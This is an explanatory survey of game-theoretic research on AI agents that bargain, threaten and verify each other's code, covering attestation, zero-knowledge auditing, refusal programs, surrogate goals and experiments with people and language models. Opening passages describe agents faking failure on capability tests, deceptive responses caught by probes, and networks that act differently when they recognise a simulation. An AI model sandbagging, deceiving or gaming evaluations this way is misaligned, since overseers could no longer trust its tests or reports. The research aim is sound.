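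It is easier for an agent to prove that it has a destructive capability than to prove that it lacks one. This favours threats and creates the conditions under which purely destructive capacity is most tempting. An agent that wants to prove it can break into a server can do so in front of a witness, and it has no reason to underperform. An agent that wants to prove it can't has no equivalent demonstration. It could fail every test while it was supposed to be unarmed, then reveal its skill once bargaining began.

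Looking inside a model might help expose a faked failure. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that look for patterns in a network's internal activity. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If only one response in a hundred were deceptive, however, about half of the alarms would be false. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that methods for interpreting networks are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

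Probes need access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds, and an inspector who copies the weights has the model. If the first agent's skill at finding flaws lies in its weights, giving them to the second agent would let the second agent make the same threat. The two threats would then cancel out, so the first agent would rather demonstrate its skill than give access to its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping weights in a few monitored locations, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from removing them. Inspectors could run probes there and leave with only the results.

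### What a verifier can learn without seeing everything

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it had complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report violations and keep spies out, but spies infiltrated the inspections in Iraq. Cryptography might replace some of this trust. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting an agent certify that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers an employer who needs to know whether someone is fit to work at heights but has no right to see the medical records. An AI system could assess the records and prove that it had done the computation correctly.

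Ideally, checking the proof would also take much less work than repeating the computation. According to the paper, researchers have found limits on such shortcuts for computations that use an outside source of answers, even when nothing has to stay secret.

Many questions about AI systems are also too vague for a mathematical proof, such as whether some code contains anything designed to harm a competitor. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes having an AI auditor answer them inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer isolated by hardware from the rest. The auditor reads the private files, answers the verifier's questions and signs the results. A limit on questions keeps the verifier from extracting more than about 80 bits of information per session, roughly equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers.

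That is far too little to copy a program or a model's weights, but it could be more than enough to reveal a weakness. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 2's weak point was in one of two places, so a single bit would have revealed it. The risk depends on which bits get out, and a limit on their number doesn't control that. Both sides also have to trust the auditor's judgement.

Reports that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Daley warns that a long series of summaries about chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring records. The laboratory may then share less, which makes the rival more uncertain and leads it to demand more access. Daley adds that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but a government must still decide how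 much of the remaining risk to accept.

Tools that let an agent prove a capability without revealing how it works could make threats easier. An agent might prove that it has an input that crashes a particular program without showing the input. The other agent would learn that a flaw exists and could start looking for it, but wouldn't know where to look. Capacities that a target could disable if it knew the details would then remain more useful as threats after disclosure, and agents would gain more by building them.

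### Knowing which program is running

DiGiovanni and Clifton left open how an agent could show that the code it has shared is the code that controls it. Hardware offers a partial answer. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes remote attestation, which lets a user verify that the expected software is running inside a trusted execution environment. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a particular output came from a particular agent, so that its operator cannot secretly substitute something else.

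An attestation covers only what runs inside the protected environment. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) points out that an agent's behaviour depends on components from several suppliers, so a verifier has to check all of them. An attestation also does not rule out arming by another system that the agent's owner runs elsewhere.

Even a perfect attestation identifies a program without explaining it. *Agentic Witnessing* notes that zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution environments can establish that a given program ran but not what it means. This hardly matters for Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, because anyone can read it and see what it will do. But if the first agent is a large neural network, the second could confirm that all its weights matched the agreed version and still not know what it would do at midnight without a deal. Running a copy might not settle the question,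 because the network might recognise the simulation and act differently.

The companies could avoid some of this problem by taking the crucial decision away from the network. For instance, the first company could send all its agent's commands through a short program that blocks any command affecting the other company's jobs. The second agent could read that program and use attestation to check that it was running, without having to predict the network's behavior. But a threat would be just as easy to read and attest if it were a few lines of code that launch the corrupting tool at midnight unless there is a deal.

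## Whether agents that read each other's code will yield to threats

Arming to make a threat is worthwhile only if the other side gives in. The half-unit rule assumes that it will, but nothing in a program game guarantees this.

Suppose again that two sides can share a surplus of 100 and get nothing if they don't agree. Each side's minimax payoff is 0, so by Tennenholtz's folk theorem any division of the 100 can be an equilibrium. Now suppose side 1 can inflict a loss of 10 on side 2 without losing anything itself. Side 2's minimax payoff drops to −10, and the equilibria now include outcomes in which side 2 hands over the whole surplus and up to 10 of its own resources, leaving it worse off than if it had never met side 1.

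A more modest program might demand 70 and destroy 10 of side 2's resources if it gets less. Side 2 does best to accept the remaining 30. If side 2's program accepts 30 but no less, side 1 can't do better than 70 either, so the two programs are in equilibrium. They would still be in equilibrium if side 1 could do no harm, because side 2 would still prefer 30 to nothing. The threat only increases side 2's loss if it refuses, from 30 to 40. It doesn't protect side 1 from large demands either. A program for side 2 that demands 90 is in equilibrium with one for side 1 that accepts 10, because side 1's minimax payoff is still 0. Side 1's ability to do harm therefore adds equilibrium outcomes that are bad for side 2 but doesn't remove any that are bad for side 1.

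Side 1 therefore needs something that selects among the equilibria if it is to get better terms from its capacity. The split-the-surplus rule would do this, giving side 1 a share of 55. Moving first would also work. If side 1 can lock in its program and show it to side 2 before side 2 chooses, it can demand almost the whole 100 plus almost all of the harm it can do. Side 1 then gains a full unit from each unit of capacity instead of half. With the costs used earlier, it builds 20 units instead of 10, and its net gain from arming is 10 instead of 2.5. If side 2 moves first, it can demand nearly everything, and side 1 gains nothing from its capacity. When a coin toss decides who moves first, side 1 gains an average of half a unit for each unit of harm it can do, the same as under the split-the-surplus rule.

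### When it helps to simulate the other player

Reading another agent's code is most useful when the problem is trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company each make $25,000. If it isn't, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice expects to be robbed, so she declines and neither makes anything.

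Now suppose the company shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. If she always did this, the company would always make the AI honest. She would then do better to save the $7,000 and trust the AI blindly, which would give the company a reason to cheat. In equilibrium, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, while the company cheats 7% of the time. Alice makes $16,250 on average and the company makes $25,000.

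Cheaper simulation makes the company cheat less, rather than making Alice simulate more, because the company has to keep her indifferent between simulating and trusting it blindly. If simulation cost $1,000, the company would cheat only 1% of the time.

In other games, simulation helps one player at the expense of the other, or harms both when they can cooperate only if the simulated player keeps some privacy. One of the examples in the 2023 paper closely resembles a threat. Alice chooses a row and Bob a column, and Alice's payoff comes first:

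| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob plays left, which is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice plays down and gets 2. But if Bob knows that Alice will simulate him and respond as well as she can, he commits to playing right. Her best response is then up, so she gets 1 and he gets 2. Being able to simulate Bob leaves Alice worse off because he can choose his move to influence hers.

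She could avoid this with a program that always chooses down, whatever Bob does. Bob would then go back to playing left. Kovařík and colleagues rule out such programs by assuming that the simulator always makes the best response to what it learns, which they say limits how widely their results apply. An agent that followed their assumption would give in to every threat that it was better off obeying than defying.

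The benefits for trust also depend on how much a simulation reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers simulated agents that can use random numbers nobody can predict, so a simulation shows only how likely the agent is to cheat. Suppose Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000, which earns each of them $20,000 if the robot is honest. She is willing to lend if it is honest at least five times in six, so Bob has no reason to submit a robot more honest than that. But if the robot is exactly that honest, Alice expects no profit to cover the cost of simulating it, so she doesn't simulate it and they make no deal.

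Simulation becomes useful again if Alice also has the option of partial trust, which halves the profit but cuts her possible loss to $25,000. She prefers full trust only if the robot is honest at least 88% of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he usually submits a robot that reaches this level, and Alice then expects about $5,900 before paying for the simulation. The 2024 paper also proves that this kind of simulation can do more good than an exact prediction when the simulated agent needs some privacy.

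### Programs that refuse to pay

Like Alice's program that ignores Bob's commitment, side 2's program in the bargaining example could accept a share of 50 or more and refuse anything less, whatever side 1 can destroy. If side 1 reads this program before deciding whether to arm, it sees that it will get 50 either way. A capacity of 10 would cost 2.5 and bring in nothing, so side 1 doesn't build it. Side 2 doesn't need to know whether side 1 is armed, so this defence requires decision transparency but not capability transparency.

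The same program works badly if side 1 has already locked in a demand for 70. Side 2 then ends up with −10, when it could have had 30 by yielding. Refusing is never the better reply to a demand that is already fixed, and it pays only if it changes what side 1 demands. Suppose side 1 will demand 70 unless it first reads a program that would refuse, in which case it settles for 50. If side 1 reads side 2's program in time with probability $r$, refusing is better for side 2 than yielding when

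$$50r - 10(1-r) > 30, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If side 1 could do no harm, the threshold would be 0.6. Threat capacity thus makes refusal somewhat riskier.

Side 2 can reduce the risk by refusing only some of the time. Suppose its program accepts a demand for 70 with probability 0.7. Side 1 then averages 49 from making the demand, slightly less than the 50 it could have had otherwise, so it still has no reason to demand 70. If side 1 makes the demand without reading the program, side 2 averages 18 instead of −10. This program does better than always yielding as long as $r$ is above 0.375. But side 1 must not be able to predict the program's random numbers, or it could demand 70 only when the program was going to accept.

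Partial refusal also helps when the sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Side 1 might make no threat but believe that it deserves 55 because it contributed more to the surplus. If side 2's program always rejected anything below 50, the sides would lose the whole surplus. If the program accepts 45 nine times in ten, side 1 averages 49.5, so side 1 still gains nothing by exaggerating, and the sides lose the surplus only a tenth of the time. But side 2 has to choose some baseline, and side 1 could call the refusal itself a threat, since side 1 would lose its entire share.

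Side 2 can refuse to pay side 1 for not using a purely destructive tool, but refusal can't stop side 1 from using arms that win fights to take what it can by force. In the example based on Skaperdas's model, a side that secretly armed could attack an unarmed opponent and get 79 instead of 50. A program that refused to offer more than 50 would only make the attack more likely.

### The race to commit first

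A program that refuses to yield works only on an opponent that reads it in time, so side 1 may prefer not to read it. If side 1 locks in its demand without reading side 2's program, and side 2 then reads side 1's, side 2 does best to yield. But side 2 can also lock in its refusal without reading side 1's program and hope that side 1 reads first. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each takes some time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that the other has too.

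DiGiovanni points out that each system may be unwilling to promise to withdraw its demand if the other's turns out to be incompatible. If the other system sees that a high demand will make this one back down, it has a reason to make one.

Agents that read each other's code can still fail to agree if they choose their programs at the same time. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

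Suppose each owner thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot unless it faces a program that never gives way. The best reply is then a program that never gives way. If both owners reason like this, both submit such programs and the owners don't meet.

Each owner is doing the best it can given its beliefs about the other, which may be wrong. This is called a subjective equilibrium. In an ordinary equilibrium, each player's choice is the best reply to what the other actually does. Much of the case for refusing threats relies on this stronger kind, because side 2 must correctly expect side 1 to look and side 1 must correctly expect side 2 to refuse.

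### Division rules that give threats less weight

Two agents could avoid this contest by agreeing in advance on a rule for dividing the surplus, and some rules reward arms less than others. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three rules in a model where two parties contest a piece of land. Each party splits its labour between making arms and producing goods. Arms raise its chance of winning a fight over the land, but both parties would rather divide the land than risk a fight for all of it.

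Under the split-the-surplus rule, both parties gain equally over their disagreement payoffs. Under the equal sacrifice rule, both give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs. A party's ideal payoff is the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than in a fight. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses both payoffs, making each party's gain over its disagreement payoff proportional to the difference between its ideal and disagreement payoffs.

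Anbarci and colleagues prove that two identical parties arm most under the split-the-surplus rule and least under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the land under all three rules, so both are better off under the rule that leads to the least arming.

A simplified version of the cluster shows why. Suppose each company values processor hours at the square root of their number, so that extra hours are worth less to a company that already has many. Without a deal, each company gets 16 hours, which it values at 4. All three rules then split the 100 hours equally. Now suppose the first company builds a tool that would cut the second's no-deal hours from 16 to 9, which lowers their value from 4 to 3. The rules give these results:

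| | First company's hours | Second company's hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Split the surplus** | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| **Equal sacrifice** | 52.6 | 47.4 |

The same tool gains the first company seven hours under the first rule and less than three under the last. Under equal sacrifice, the tool matters only because it raises the company's ideal payoff, and it would add only a few hours to the 84 the company could already hope for.

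The difference disappears if the companies value every hour equally or can pay each other in money that both value equally. With a surplus of 100 and a harm of 10, side 1's ideal payoff is 110 and side 2's is 100. If each gives up 55, they end up with 55 and 45, the same result as under the split-the-surplus and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. All three rules may therefore reward threats equally when AI agents can easily make payments.

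Anbarci and colleagues interpret a rule that gives little weight to arms as a norm against threats. They suggest that diplomats who condemn threats while their countries arm may be helping to maintain such a norm. In their simulations of unequal parties, equal sacrifice remained the best rule for both unless the differences between them were large. But a party that has already armed would do better under the split-the-surplus rule, so the norm has to bind both parties before they arm. Programs could make the norm binding, as long as both agents chose the same rule.

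Trade can strengthen the effect. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, add goods that the two countries can exchange if they settle but not if they fight. If the goods are different enough, neither country would want to control the whole resource, because it would then have nobody to trade with. Each country's ideal payoff then doesn't depend on arms, so under equal sacrifice neither country arms. With gains from trade in a certain range, even the split-the-surplus rule has an equilibrium without arms, though it has another in which both countries arm. The rule from Nash's 1950 paper always leads to some arming in this model.

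Agents could also adopt a rule that ignores threats entirely. In 2022, a writer using the name Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, which is meant to resist threats in this way. Macé and colleagues' *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a 2022 solution by Diffractor that replaces the usual disagreement point with a more favourable one, where each player gets the lowest payoff it would receive across all efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse.

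Destroying resources is never efficient if both sides could have kept them. In the example with a surplus of 100, the efficient outcomes are divisions of the 100, and the worst of them for either side is 0. Bargaining therefore starts from 0 for each side, whether or not side 1 can inflict a loss of 10. An equal split of the gains gives each side 50, so side 1 gains nothing from a purely destructive capacity. By contrast, Kalai and Kalai's coco value takes the threat into account and gives side 1 a share of 55.

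Agents still have to want to use the rule, and Macé and colleagues note that Diffractor's work doesn't address how they would coordinate on it. A side that has already built a capacity of 10 would rather use the coco value, and one that expects to win a fight won't accept a rule that gives it less than fighting would.

### Threats that do less damage

Another approach is to limit the damage when agents make incompatible demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider people who send representatives to play a game for them and don't know how the representatives will play. The people can sometimes change the representatives' instructions in a way that leaves everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement. For example, two countries that would otherwise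 fight over some territory could hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

Under the lottery, a country with a 70% chance of winning the war has a 70% chance of getting the territory, but nobody gets hurt. DiGiovanni considers it an advantage that the lottery preserves each side's odds, because agents don't have to agree on what is fair and neither has to give up bargaining power.

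DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements from programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default program, which it uses against any opponent that doesn't renegotiate. When two renegotiating programs meet, they first work out what their defaults would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they play that improvement instead. Otherwise, they stick with their defaults. In the scheduling example, both assistants could keep insisting on their favourite slots but agree to meet in slot 3 if neither gives way.

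The owners might still disagree about which improvement to use, just as they disagreed about the slots, so the programs can propose sets of acceptable outcomes instead of single ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to add outcomes that guarantee both players at least their own lowest payoffs among the efficient outcomes. Diffractor's solution starts from these same payoffs, which are 1 for each owner in the scheduling example.

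Macé and colleagues explain the idea with two countries that can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war in which each loses 50. Suppose they agree that if their demands are incompatible, both will get nothing instead of fighting. If the talks succeed, the agreement changes nothing, and if they fail, each country avoids losing 50. The agreement gives neither country a reason to demand more, because getting nothing is no better than conceding the whole territory.

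The guarantee is modest, though. Suppose two sides are bargaining over a surplus of 100. Side 1's default program demands 70 and destroys 10 of side 2's value if refused, while side 2's rejects anything below 50. Without renegotiation, side 1 gets 0 and side 2 gets −10. The result guarantees each side at least 0, so side 2 keeps its 10, but the sides may still waste the surplus. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that some beliefs lead players to do no better than this, even with repeated renegotiation.

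The assumptions also look less secure than they did. The most important is that no player expects its own willingness to renegotiate to make the other bargain harder. Macé and colleagues originally called the assumptions about beliefs "mild". They have since toned down such statements, according to a note of July 2026, and now call the assumptions "arguably strong". Lukas Finnveden had pointed out that the 2024 version of the program offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively against it. DiGiovanni thinks that making the offer only if the opponent does not do this would solve the problem, but has not yet confirmed it formally. The program would then need to verify how its opponent would have behaved towards a different program, not only what it does now.

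### Surrogate goals

An agent could achieve something similar by adopting a surrogate goal, a new goal meant to make others threaten it instead of something that really matters. In the cluster, the second company could train its agent to mind the deletion of a worthless test file slightly more than the loss of 20 hours of real work. The first company's agent could then threaten to delete the file and still get 60 of the 100 hours. If the talks failed, it would delete the file, and the second company would keep its default 30 hours instead of dropping to 10.

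For this to work, the second agent must be as willing to give in to a threat against the file as to one against the jobs. If the first agent suspects that the second company will overrule its agent when only the file is at stake, it will go back to threatening the jobs. DiGiovanni adds that the threat against the file should be slightly less burdensome for the first agent to carry out, so that it has a reason to switch. The file should also be no easier to reach than the jobs. Otherwise, agents that could never have corrupted the jobs could threaten the second company by targeting the file.

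Even a perfect surrogate goal does not remove the incentive to arm. The first company still gains ten hours by building a tool that can threaten whatever the second agent cares about. Safe Pareto improvements generally leave this incentive in place, because they are designed to change what happens when bargaining fails without changing what each side can demand.

Safe Pareto improvements may even encourage arming, through the same moral hazard that Meirowitz and colleagues found in peace talks. Suppose two sides use the half-unit rule, but talks fail 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, and a side that carries out a threat loses half a unit for each unit of harm it inflicts. Each unit of capacity then brings its owner a quarter of a unit when talks succeed and a loss of half a unit when they fail, for an average gain of 0.1. With the same arming costs as before, each side builds 2 units.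 If a safe Pareto improvement makes failed talks harmless but leaves the terms of a deal unchanged, the average gain rises to 0.2 and each side builds 4 units.

Both sides still benefit in this example. Each loses an average of 0.7 to arms and carried-out threats without the improvement, but only 0.4 with it, all on arms. But if talks failed a third of the time, the risk would keep both sides unarmed without the improvement. With it, each side would build 3.3 units of arms, losing about 0.28 and gaining nothing, because their threats would cancel out.

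DiGiovanni recognises a similar danger for demands, which agents may raise if they expect that a bargaining failure would do little damage. Other agents would then be wary of joining. One proposed safeguard, participation independence, requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins. A stricter one, foreknowledge independence, requires it to make the demand it would have chosen if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't join. For example, an agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it chose 60% only because it expected the counterpart to join and would otherwise have demanded 50%.

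To prevent extra arming, the stricter condition would have to cover investments as well as demands. In the example where talks fail 20% of the time, each side would have to stop at 2 units, the number it would build if no improvement were available. Oesterheld has raised a related concern that someone who plans to adopt a surrogate goal years from now may make many other decisions differently in the meantime. Another agent would find it hard to verify what someone would have built if surrogate goals did not exist.

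Agents could instead give up some of their capacity. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies safe Pareto improvements through "disarmament", in which players commit not to take certain actions. Other players can detect a broken promise by watching the game, so nobody has to read any code. Under the half-unit rule, if side 1 can inflict 10 and side 2 can inflict 4, they divide the surplus 53–47. If they cut their capacities to 6 and zero, the division stays the same and both have less to lose if talks fail. Side 1 will not willingly cut further unless side 2 compensates it, because reducing its lead would shrink its share.

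### Agents that choose not to look

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) treats transparency as something that agents control, whereas most of these models take it as given. In the first phase, each of two agents can commit to constraints on how it will bargain, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Bargaining starts only once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The agents can commit at different times and in stages, unlike in the standard program game, where they submit complete programs simultaneously.

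Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program, perhaps one that refuses threats and renegotiates when talks fail, but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. Bob might use the delay to lock in a high demand. He would do this only if he expected the demand to influence her, so she may stop receiving messages from him until her own commitment is ready. A threat he makes in the meantime can't improve his terms, because Alice won't learn of it before she commits. If he expects this, he also has no reason to arm himself to make such a threat.

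Bob can close his channel for the same reason. Each may then lock in a program without knowing what the other has done, and they could end up with one demanding 70 and the other refusing to accept less than 50. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will correctly predict each other or reach an equilibrium, but the model does leave out private information, commitments that are only partly credible, and reputation. Reputation could favour an agent known for never looking at threats.

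Closing a channel also delays some kinds of cooperation. A program like FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof about the other program, so an agent can't use one until it reads its counterpart's code. And closing the channel will deter Bob only if he can verify that Alice has done it. If she merely says that she isn't looking, he may lock in his demand anyway, assuming that she will see it and give way.

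## What experiments with people and language models show

Most of the predictions so far come from models in which each side works out what the other will do. Researchers have tested parts of these predictions in the laboratory, first with students who spent small amounts of real money on imaginary weapons, and more recently with language models that write programs or bargain over groceries.

### Weapons in plain sight

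In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let people arm and varied whether they could see each other's weapons. Pairs of students in Australia played simple lotteries for 12 rounds, earning between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars a round. In each round, a player could buy a "rocket" for one dollar and could pay 1.50 dollars to strike. If the player with more rockets struck, the other player lost all their lottery earnings so far and 90% of any later ones. If the player with fewer rockets struck, only the striker suffered these losses. If they had the same number, both players did. Striking never made money, so players who cared only about money would have had no reason to arm or strike.

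| | Rockets visible | Rockets hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs in which someone struck** | 45% | 10% |
| **Average spending on rockets (dollars)** | 7.22 | 7.60 |
| **Average spending in pairs without a strike (dollars)** | 10.38 | 7.96 |

Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes. With visible rockets, one player pulled ahead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and the leader struck in 13 of those, usually at once. With hidden rockets, one player pulled ahead in 16 pairs, and nobody struck in those. This supports Baliga and Sjöström's claim that doubt can deter an attack. It gives less support to the idea that doubt can substitute for weapons, because average spending was about the same in both conditions.

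That average may hide an effect, because early strikes cut short many of the arms races in which players could see each other's rockets. In pairs that avoided a strike, players spent about 30% more when the rockets were visible. Abbink and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive, because pairs that stayed peaceful with visible rockets may differ from pairs that stayed peaceful with hidden ones.

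Nobody armed in secret in the earlier example of purely destructive capacity, but the students, whose rockets also protected them, did. Of those who bought rockets, 82% said they wanted insurance against a strike, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. Protection works whether or not the other side knows about it, so secrecy does little to discourage people from buying it.

In another version, 26 pairs with visible rockets also had a minute in each round to divide seven dollars. One player started half a rocket ahead. Strikes occurred in 27% of these pairs, compared with 70% of pairs that had the same head start but nothing to bargain over. Among the pairs that stayed at peace, 89% of the bargains were equal splits. An extra rocket raised its owner's demand by about three cents a round, and the effect was statistically weak. A one-dollar rocket bought in the first round would have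 earned back less than 40 cents over the rest of the game.

The half-unit rule predicts a much larger return, but it assumes that each side has visibly committed to carrying out its threat. The students could not commit themselves to striking if the other refused a demand, and striking would have lost them money and all future bargains. The experiment therefore shows that visible capacity may bring little gain without a visible commitment to use it. Every pair that bargained could see the rockets, so the experiment cannot show whether visibility changed the terms.

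Visible arms can also discourage fighting. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues had pairs choose their arms, see each other's choices and then split a prize or fight over it. When larger arsenals made fighting more destructive, people cooperated nearly a third more often than when the damage was fixed. They also cooperated more when arms were cheaper, because they bought more of them. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) had people choose between production and protection before bargaining. Most invested too much in preparing for disagreement, yet many then compromised even when fighting would have been more profitable.

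### Fighting with nothing to hide

If hidden strength were the only obstacle to agreement, people who knew each other's strength would always settle. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, tested this with 288 students in Munich. Two players could divide a prize of 549 points or compete for it in a lottery, where the stronger player paid less for each chance of winning. The experimenters assigned the strengths and told both players what they were. In some sessions, the computer proposed the split-the-surplus division, and the players fought if either rejected it. In others, each player named a demand, and they fought if the demands added up to more than the prize. The table gives the share of pairs that fought:

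| | Nearly equal strength | Very unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer proposes a division** | 34% | 36% |
| **Players make demands** | 27% | 53% |

Capability transparency could not have prevented these fights, since the players already had it. Players who made demands still had to guess what the other would demand, and reading the other's decision procedure might have helped. But players who received a proposal had nothing to guess, and they still fought about a third of the time. The weaker player rejected the proposal more often, perhaps because fighting offered the only chance to finish ahead.

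The stronger players also gained less from their position than the split-the-surplus rule predicts. When players made their own demands and reached a deal, the weaker one often got almost all the points saved by avoiding a fight. When strengths were very unequal, the stronger player could expect about 332 points from a fight, so such a deal gives it little more, compared with 427 under the rule. If all bargaining went this way, a purely destructive tool would gain its owner nothing, because it lowers only the other side's no-deal payoff.

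Anbarci and Feltovich varied the disagreement payoffs directly in experiments that Herbst and colleagues mention. People responded less than theory predicts and stayed close to an equal split, which suggests that the half-unit rule overstates what people can gain from a threat. An equal division doesn't guarantee peace between unequal players, though. In a 2014 experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues, which Herbst and colleagues also describe, players could settle by tossing a coin for the prize, but they fought 40% of the time.

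*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested Fearon's other explanation for war, in which a rising side cannot promise to remain moderate. Two players divide ten tokens now and ten more later. A fight costs each of them five tokens, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight now but only a 30% chance later. Fighting now is therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, more than the ten the rising player can hand over immediately.

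Declining players attacked at the first stage 57% of the time, but this fell to 44% when the rising player could bind itself in advance to a second offer. Announcements that did not bind the rising player had no detectable effect. The drop with binding offers is some of the best evidence that commitments AI agents might make through readable code could prevent wars, but it was much smaller than theory predicts. Over 40% of the binding offers were worth less than 11 tokens in total. Even when the offers were worth at least that much, declining players attacked 32% of the time.

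In an experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2012), one player could pay the other to avoid a conflict. Binding payments reduced conflict, but 30% of the people who received a binding offer rejected it. People may reject a profitable deal because they find it unfair or would rather gamble. An AI agent might not share those motives, so these results are weak evidence of how often AI agents would fight.

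### Language models that write and read programs

Agents can use each other's code only if they can understand it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Current models are much stronger than o4-mini and would probably do better.

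In the earlier arming example, an agent had no reason to arm if the other side would recognise an arming program more than half the time. An accuracy of 84% would be more than enough to remove the reason to arm, if it carried over to that example. But nobody had written these 239 programs to fool a reader, and an agent that planned to arm would have a reason to disguise its code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of a model called Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds. Between matches, each agent could read the program its opponent had just used before writing a new one. The agents played either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for any coin it takes, but loses two when its opponent takes a coin of the player's colour.

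The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and were the only ones to make much use of feints, which are programs written mainly to mislead their readers. Yet they did not score much higher than their opponents. All three types tended to score best against cooperative agents, which lost only moderately to the others.

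The researchers simulated populations in which agents that scored well became more common, to see which types would last. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. This fits the theory of program games, which allows both good and bad equilibria under full transparency.

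The agents' programs also inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and later responded mainly to how the opponent had played. An opponent's past play would be a poor substitute for its code if an agent needed to judge a threat that nobody had yet carried out.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models repeatedly rewrote their programs in response to another agent's code. The method worked in simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. These agents had little reason to threaten each other, and neither they nor Kimi K2 could buy any means of doing harm. Every agent in both studies could read the other's code, so neither study shows what would happen without transparency.

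### How much a program needs to know

Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency, using eight fixed programs instead of language models. They worked out how each program would act against every other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and had a computer check their proofs. Two of the results depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, so they repeated the analysis for both possible answers.

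They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes. A program cooperates if it is confident enough that it faces an opponent with which it would cooperate. When programs required 80% confidence, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 or lower for programs that required 50% confidence, and full transparency for those that required certainty. The other answer to the proof question removes the single sharp threshold, but populations can still reach full cooperation at high transparency.

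A little transparency may therefore have no effect until a slight increase changes the outcome completely. Full cooperation also requires both players to check, at least some of the time, that the other will cooperate. With full transparency, every fully cooperative equilibrium among the eight programs requires both players to use DupocBot at least one time in nine. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate.

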